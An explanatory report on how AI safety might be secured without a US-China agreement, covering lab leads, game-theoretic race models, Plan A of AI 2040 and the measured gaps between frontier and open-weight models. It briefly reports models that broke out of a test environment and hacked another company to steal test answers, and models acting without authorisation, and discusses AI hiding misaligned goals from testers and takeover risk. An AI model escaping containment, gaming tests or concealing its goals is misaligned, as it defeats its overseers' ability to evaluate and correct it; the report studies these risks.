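# AI futures in which safety is secured without international cooperation

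## Why cooperation is thought necessary, and the paths that do without it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Building these models depends on compute, the specialised computing power used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The companies compete for customers and investors, and the American and Chinese governments compete over the same technology.

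AI already does part of the work of building AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If AI systems come to design and train their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation could build the next one faster than people could. The period between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over is usually called takeoff, whether it lasts months or years. Superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, would come after that. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the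 ending*.

The fear is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage developers need enough time to make sure the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity, and that they fail if they run out of time at any stage. He thinks it helps a lot that AI can do much of the safety research, but the time those AIs have still matters.

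Kokotajlo explains why fixing faults as they appear may not be enough. A capable AI with the wrong goals might notice this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so testers would not quickly learn that anything was wrong. Developers may also have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, and those delays add up. They also face a safety tax, which is the extra time or compute a safe system needs, or the performance it gives up, compared with an unsafe one. Kokotajlo compares this to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. A developer in a close race has an obvious reason to skimp on safety.

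### The argument that nobody can slow down alone

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

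The letter drew 1,224 signatures within about a day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. They were a small minority but included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

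Press coverage stated the signatories' worry more firmly. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that experts think no single company can credibly slow down, because less cautious rivals would take its place. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made the same point about countries. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, saying in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

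Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate (here, go slowly) or defect (rush). Both would rather that both go slowly than that both rush. But each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. On this account, good intentions cannot help, and only an outside mechanism such as an enforceable agreement can change the result.

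Carlsmith doubts that the AI race has to take this form. He imagines two countries. If the first builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise it leads the world order. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between those two.

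Putting values on these outcomes makes it possible to see when his point holds. Let an order that the first country leads be worth 1 to it, extinction 0, and an order that the rival leads some value *v* between 0 and 1. Take the midpoint for the shared order, and suppose that when both rush each wins half the time. The first country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
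|---|---|---|
| **First country goes slowly** | 0.45 × (1 + *v*) | 0.4*v* |
| **First country rushes** | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

Rushing is always the better response to a rival that rushes, but going slowly is the better response to a rival that goes slowly if *v* is above one ninth. Below that threshold, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma. Above it, if the rival reasons in the same way, the game is a stag hunt, in which it is stable for both to go slowly or for both to rush, and each player wants to match the other. Much therefore depends on how bad each government thinks life under its rival's order would be, and on whether it believes the risk figures. Carlsmith concedes that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does, and would not want a deal.

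In a stag hunt, a player is still worse off for slowing down alone, so Carlsmith's correction does not by itself open a path without cooperation. A lead can open one, a lead being the time a rival would need to reach a competitor's present capability. The table assumes that slowing down alone means losing the race, but a competitor with a lead can still arrive first if it slows by less than that time.

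Companies have already slowed down alone to a small degree. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, though Fortune (2026) reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. This is evidence against the strictest version of the claim that no lab can slow down alone, but it is little evidence about whether a lab could pause long enough to let a rival overtake it.

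### Why an agreement may not come, or may not help

Diplomacy in late 2026 has produced talks but no limits on AI. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, he said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

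None of this slows development. At the same Shenzhen gathering, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported warm words but no major breakthrough, and noted that the US had imposed new curbs on China's access to technology only days before. Carlsmith warns against reading too much into this climate. He argues that political will could change quickly once AI visibly disrupts people's lives, and that in a stag hunt, believing that the other side will never cooperate can be self-fulfilling.

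Even a signed agreement might not hold. Parties could cheat in secret or withdraw when it suited them, and some countries might never join. The most detailed attempt to deal with this is Plan A, the main proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped with the writing, gives the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The essay also cites the record of arms control. Russia and the United States let New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, lapse in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran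 barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore has to achieve its aims before the agreement breaks down.

To discourage cheating, Plan A lets each side destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal collapses, either through remote kill switches or because the centres are sited in third countries. Critics object that the scenario describes the destruction in detail but not how the two governments would settle a dispute before reaching that point. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows whether missiles are in the air. Nobody has an equivalent for dangerous training runs, and leaders would be relying on experts who disagree. One side might also destroy the other's data centres for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI.

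The critics also doubt that China would want such a deal. It leads in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots, and may not believe that trailing by some months in AI would be ruinous. Defenders of the plan reply that whichever side is behind has the stronger reason to sign, so if China caught up, the Americans might become keener to sign. This reply answers the objection about China's motive better than the one about disputes.

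The other reason to consider paths without an agreement is that an agreement could work and still do harm. Carlsmith's main concern is that many forms of international restraint concentrate power and centralise AI development, because someone has to check compliance. No world body now has the authority a national government has at home, and he is unsure that creating one would be desirable even if it lowered the risk from AI. He also worries about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian states.

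Critics of AI 2040 give specific examples of the first concern. Plan A's inspectors would have physical access to the computers that run AI, and AI 2040 expects most of the economy to run on AI. On one critic's reading, full protection from data retention would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and a weaker, probabilistic protection at most 100 million, while up to 100 billion would have neither. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

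How much the risk of concentrated power counts against cooperation depends on the alternative. Kokotajlo fears that without a deal, one to three companies could take over most jobs while secretly deciding what values their AIs hold. Plan A would make companies publish their research methods and let several companies in several countries reach the frontier, while customers' use of AI is supposed to stay private. Carlsmith notes that restraint by a single actor creates less pressure towards centralisation, since it doesn't need anyone else's compliance. A company that slows down alone needs no global inspectorate, but it does need to be well ahead of everyone else, which is also a concentration of power. The worry about authoritarian states applies more to a country that slows down alone than to one that slows down under a verified deal.

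### The paths without an agreement

In the debate between these plans, international cooperation means an agreement between rival states, above all the United States and China, to limit or pace AI development, with or without verification. This excludes domestic law, company policy, and pacts among American companies like the one the state lawmakers demanded. It also excludes channels for reporting incidents, which don't limit development, and deterrence, which requires no agreement. Carlsmith discusses a deterrence proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which countries hold back because each fears that the other will sabotage its AI projects. He thinks this arrangement looks dangerously unstable.

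The most direct of the remaining paths is for a leading company to slow capability work and use its lead to work on safety. It might do so shortly before the handoff, the point at which a developer lets AI systems manage further AI development and safety work. The company gets only as much time as its lead allows, and rivals can shorten that lead through distillation, an inexpensive method of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, but Carlsmith holds that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. He roughly estimates that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a misaligned takeover by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

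A government can also slow its own companies by law, so that none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about treaties, though still fairly pessimistic, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If governments don't act, a single developer can still accept the safety tax whatever the others do. Carlsmith's extreme case is a developer that drops out of the race and publishes safety research that everyone can use. The remaining racers would be as dangerous as before unless they used that research.

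Two more paths do not require anyone to slow down. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means speeding up protective technologies, such as secure software and vaccines, relative to harmful ones. In a race to the top, developers compete by copying or outdoing each other's safety practices. One way they can do this is by publishing frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous capability levels to required safeguards.

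AI 2040's authors sort the possible futures by letter, and other writers have picked up the labels:

| Plan | What happens | Agreement between rival states? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together and verify it | Yes |
| B | One side sabotages the other's AI development | No |
| C+ | A government regulates its own companies | No |
| C | A leading company slows down by itself | No |
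| D | Companies race at close to full speed | No |
| S | AI development halts indefinitely | Yes, if the halt is to hold worldwide |

The line between C and D is blurry because, as thezvi observes, much depends on how little slowing still counts. The letters also mean different things in different authors' lists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had already used A to E for a similar list. His Plan A also requires strong international cooperation, and in his Plan C a leading company also uses its lead, of two to nine months. But in his Plan B the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work, with no mention of sabotage, and in his Plan D a small team inside a company works with little support from above.

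These writers also mix three kinds of claim. A forecast is what an author expects to happen, preferably with a probability. A recommendation is about what somebody ought to do. A scenario is a story worked out step by step, and people write them to forecast, to recommend or simply to test ideas. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can check their plans against very different futures.

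AI 2040 is explicitly a recommendation in the form of a scenario, and its authors at the AI Futures Project put the chance of anything like Plan A at 5 to 20%. Astral Codex Ten explains that the American government chooses wisely in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves as they think it really would. Doubting that Washington would be so sensible is therefore not an objection to the scenario, but doubting that China would accept the deal is, because the authors meant China's consent as a prediction.

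## When the leader of a race can afford to be careful

A leader that slows down is protected by its lead only if its rivals don't respond by dropping their own precautions and overtaking it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how much care a lead of a given size allows, and a series of later models builds on it. The teams in the model sign no treaty, and the leader's level of safety follows from each team looking after its own interests.

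### How a lead turns into safety

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it values a rival's safe win no more than a disaster. In Carlsmith's two-country game, a country that valued its rival's world order at *v* had an enmity of 1 − *v*.

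Capability and safety are on the same scale here. A team that gives up every precaution raises its score by 1, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that gain.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader wins, and the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
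- It can overtake. To close the gap it has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is less than *s* − Δ.

The follower stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing its place, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule for the top team. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

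With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and an enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and would get slightly less by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower would get 0.25 by staying behind and nearly 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With *e* = 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken, and the risk is 80%. The leader can choose full safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

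The follower holds back because it values a risky win of its own less than a safer win by the leader, not out of goodwill. It must therefore believe in the danger. A follower that thinks the danger is imaginary will overtake whenever it can, which is whenever *s* is above Δ. The result is then the same as when *e* = 1, however friendly the two sides are. So persuading a rival that the risk is real can help a leader as much as improving relations with it.

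### More teams and more information

To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. A high *μ* means skill and resources decide the race and cutting corners adds little. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. With *μ* = 2, enmity *e* = 1 and capabilities known to all, their formula gives a disaster risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 23% and 45%.

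In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms similarly shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to the literature summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

The less intuitive result concerns what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability (including their own), each team knows only its own, or everybody knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these disaster risks:

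| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Such a team has an even chance of already being ahead, in which case cutting safety only adds risk to a race it would have won. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is known to all, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. Adding teams also has a different effect when each knows only its own capability. At high *μ* it makes the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

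The last column matters most for a leader that wants to slow down alone. The leader can be careful if it knows that it is far ahead, but learning that a rival is close makes it less careful. The table averages over both kinds of news, which on average can make the leader either more or less careful.

### Luck, and followers that fall behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so two teams that know they are evenly matched will drop every precaution. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its two-state race, a state with score *k* beats a rival with score *k′* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k* − *k′*))), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 73% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and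 the leader's safety returns to the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

Luck makes states less reckless even in close races. Suppose two evenly matched states both choose safety *s*. If one cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount, and winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now wins less safely. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*), or at full safety if that is above 1. With *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, two tied states choose a safety level of 0.4, the same level a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses when there is no luck.

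Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are more dangerous under most conditions, and that the effect of information depends on decisiveness. With *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, states that know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, run a more dangerous race when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6 and a less dangerous one when it is below that. This knowledge discourages a state that is far behind, but it makes closely matched states cut corners, and luck weakens this second effect.

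The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, but it was already in the lead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A leader has to know it is ahead to benefit from its lead. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, by contrast, showed the Americans that the race was close, and they put their own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not a test of it. The danger in the missile race was also a large arms build-up, which is not quite the same as skimping on the safety of a new technology.

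Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and both choose less safety. A leader that slows down alone would still not control its rival's tests.

The size of the gap has a more complicated effect once states can learn over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that gradually come to understand a technology. Each can deploy it early, at some risk to both, or wait until it knows how to use it more safely. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys early because that is its best chance of winning. In that case,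 catching up lowers the shared risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a smaller gap between two teams with known capabilities never makes the race safer.

The disagreement comes largely from how each model ends the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead can shut the follower out by cutting its own safety a little. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind still has some chance of succeeding first in any period, so a desperate one may gamble on it. A lead therefore protects the leader best when it is wide enough that the follower sees little hope in gambling.

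In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. These results may not carry over to companies with boards and regulators, but they suggest that willingness to take risks is not just a fixed trait of each competitor.

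### Cheaper safety can invite more risk

If full precautions set the leader back only a little, a small lead should be enough for it to take them. This holds in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a higher *μ* always lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and links the two ideas by noting that the higher *μ* is, the smaller the share of its score a firm is likely to give up for a given level of safety.

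But when safety becomes easier to achieve, a developer can also use the gain to build something more powerful. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem, in which companies choose how much performance to aim for and accept more risk to get more of it. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, calls the mechanism risk compensation in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, meaning that people take more risks when an activity becomes safer.

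Suppose a company is willing to accept a 20% risk of disaster for its most competitive product, and a breakthrough halves that product's risk to 10%. The company could keep the product and the extra safety. But its rivals have the breakthrough too, so they all build more powerful systems to stay competitive, and the risk goes back up towards 20%.

This doesn't happen when a company is already at a performance boundary, where extra performance is prohibitively expensive. Such a company can't trade the safety improvement for more performance, so its systems just become safer. Small advances in safety may therefore help most with the least careful developers, since they are the most likely to be at the boundary already. For developers that are somewhat careful, only large advances are sure to lower the total risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that an advance could increase the total risk, but only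 under restrictive assumptions, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. A more realistic worry is that part of the benefit would be lost. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself pushes the performance boundary outwards.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a study of compute pricing, concludes that subsidising safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make a race safer either if they are only slightly more safety-conscious than their competitors.

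### Races without a finish line

In all these models somebody eventually wins. Companies in a real market may go on competing, with each new AI model earning money until a better one replaces it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms in such a race. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and can start again after a pause. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises by itself at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

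A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's capability grows. Start with the firms level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and let the risk above it be a constant rate *λ*. If both keep pace with safety, they face no risk and their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, but disaster arrives at rate *λ*. Comparing the two gives three outcomes:

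- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing pays better than pacing even when both firms do it. Lasting restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm can secure the racing payoff whatever the other does.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing all the time is not an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm gains by pacing itself for a while.
- In between, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

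The middle range resembles the stag hunt in Carlsmith's example, and the leader's choice there can be very close. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If it expects the follower to pace itself after catching up, it slows to the speed of safety, lets the follower draw level, and the two continue together without risk. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races at once, because that earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down.

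In a race with a finish line, the leader only has to cross it first, so it can use any surplus lead for safety without risking the win. In this model there is no finish line. Every bit of the lead earns money, and a wider gap makes the leader less willing to wait for the follower. A leader that does slow down also gives up its lead completely, so the model is a poor description of a company that hopes to give up a few months and stay in front, but a better one of a company that hopes others will follow its example.

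Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's progress only after a delay, as when a company uses its best models internally before releasing them. A long delay lets a firm build a larger secret lead before its rival can respond. Pacing can survive any delay if the risk is high enough, and can't survive at all if the risk is low. For part of the middle range, it can survive only if the delay is short enough.

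An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop but can't restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they push the technology no further than a definite limit. If they find out very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Better monitoring can also backfire for a time if the firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, because each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

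Armstrong and colleagues find ignorance safest because the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. When firms can respond to each other, seeing what their rivals do makes restraint possible. Frontier companies do see and respond to each other's releases, so the later models are probably a better guide here. But the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about profits, and their own spending doesn't affect how fast safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of the harm to society.

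### Leaks and unknown dangers

All of these models assume that rivals progress only through their own work, but in practice a follower can copy, steal or distil what the leader has built. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two, but their model leaves out spying. Under the basic rule, if the follower copies half of a lead of 0.2 while the leader is being careful, the lead falls to 0.1, and at *e* = 0.5 the level of safety the leader can sustain falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A leader that slows down also gives its rivals more time to copy.

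The models also assume that developers know the risk of disaster. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know that safety *s* means a disaster risk of exactly 1 − *s*, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models know the risk at each level of technology. Real developers learn about the risk as they go. An alarming incident could convince a follower of the danger and make it hold back, which would let the leader be more careful. Reassuring tests could do the opposite, and they might be wrong if an AI hides its goals, as Kokotajlo fears.

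### Lead, enmity and the cost of safety

The basic rule can be stated in terms of time. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and full safety delays any team by *T* months, with partial safety causing a proportionally shorter delay. *T* is the safety tax measured in time. The lead on the model's own scale is then Δ = *L*/*T*, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and *L*/(*eT*). The leader can be fully safe if *L* is at least *eT*.

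For a lead of three months, the rule gives these risks of disaster:

| Cost of full safety | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **6 months** | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **12 months** | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The numbers only illustrate the rule, since nobody has measured *e*, and *T* is very uncertain. But the rule helps show where people disagree. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, which in these terms means *T* is much longer than three months. Someone more hopeful about a leader slowing down alone may think *T* is smaller, or that the rival would prefer a safe loss to a dangerous win.

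A large lead, low enmity and safety measures that take few resources can partly substitute for one another. Low enmity helps most reliably, because lower enmity never makes the race riskier in either Armstrong and colleagues' model or Emery-Xu and colleagues'. A leader might reduce enmity without a treaty, for instance by committing to share the benefits of its AI with the losers. A lead, by contrast, should be wide enough to discourage a hostile follower from gambling, and the resources needed for safety have to fall a lot before developers stop putting what they save into performance.

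The rule gives the most safety a leader can choose without losing the race. The leader in the model chooses that much because it wants its own AI to be safe, but a real leader may choose less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

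## How long a lead lasts and how it can be lengthened

Of the three quantities that decide how careful a leader can be, analysts regularly measure only the lead. They do this by finding when the leaders first had a model as good as a follower's newest one. They compare American companies with each other, the United States with China, and closed models, which their makers keep private and sell access to, with open-weight ones. The figures for Chinese and open-weight models largely overlap because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies.

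### The gaps in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the leading American companies were almost level in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February and scored 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks later and scored 156.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and scored 156.2, about eight weeks after Google had reached that level. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, roughly matched the models of early February.

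Differences this small are well within the index's margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, scored 158.2 in late April, with a range of 155 to 166. Comparing release dates also misses models that companies hold back, such as Anthropic's more powerful Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners in April. Still, a company that wants to slow down by itself should probably assume that its nearest American rival is no more than two months behind, and may not be behind at all.

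Chinese companies trailed by more. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and around 7 points.

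The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the test, as DeepSeek's V4 model shows. DeepSeek itself put V4 about 3 to 6 months behind the best models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested V4's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran V4 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

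| Who estimated V4's lag | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported by CFR | The company's own comparison | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

Part of the spread arises because developers can prepare for some tests. A company can tune a model towards well-known public tests, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. Two of CAISI's benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may somewhat overstate the gap, though, because the people who run them often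 use outside hosting companies, which may run open models less well than the models' developers do.

Followers also seem to find long tasks harder than short ones. AISI found this for both Chinese models it tested, although it treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. In a very different field, reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months.

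It is less clear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then shrank to 4 to 7 months. CFR put the overall American lead at roughly seven months and thought it might be widening, because American companies use AI to develop their next models. These findings are compatible because AISI measured how long followers took to match what the leaders could do by February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

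Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was an early test of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack. The best American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code they chose on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 never achieved it. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, so it was not hopelessly far behind.

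Nobody can convert that shortfall into months yet. All the figures in months measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, but a leader that wants to slow down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with a popular index of model intelligence. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long the remaining nine points would take.

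A follower can also hurt a leader commercially without catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks and longer independent jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. A company that slows down would face cheaper competition for much of its business long before a rival passed its best model.

As a rough illustration, suppose full safety takes 12 months and the rival's enmity is at its maximum of 1. The racing rule then gives a disaster risk of 83% for a two-month lead over another American company and 42% for a seven-month lead over China. An American company can use the longer lead only if its American rivals slow down too, which requires a law, a merger or an unusual degree of trust. Measures that widen the gap with China, including export controls, do not widen the two-month gap between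 American companies.

### How a lead leaks

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the cheapest way for a trailing developer to keep up with the leader. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines. Chinese developers also use American models as research assistants, which speeds up their own work.

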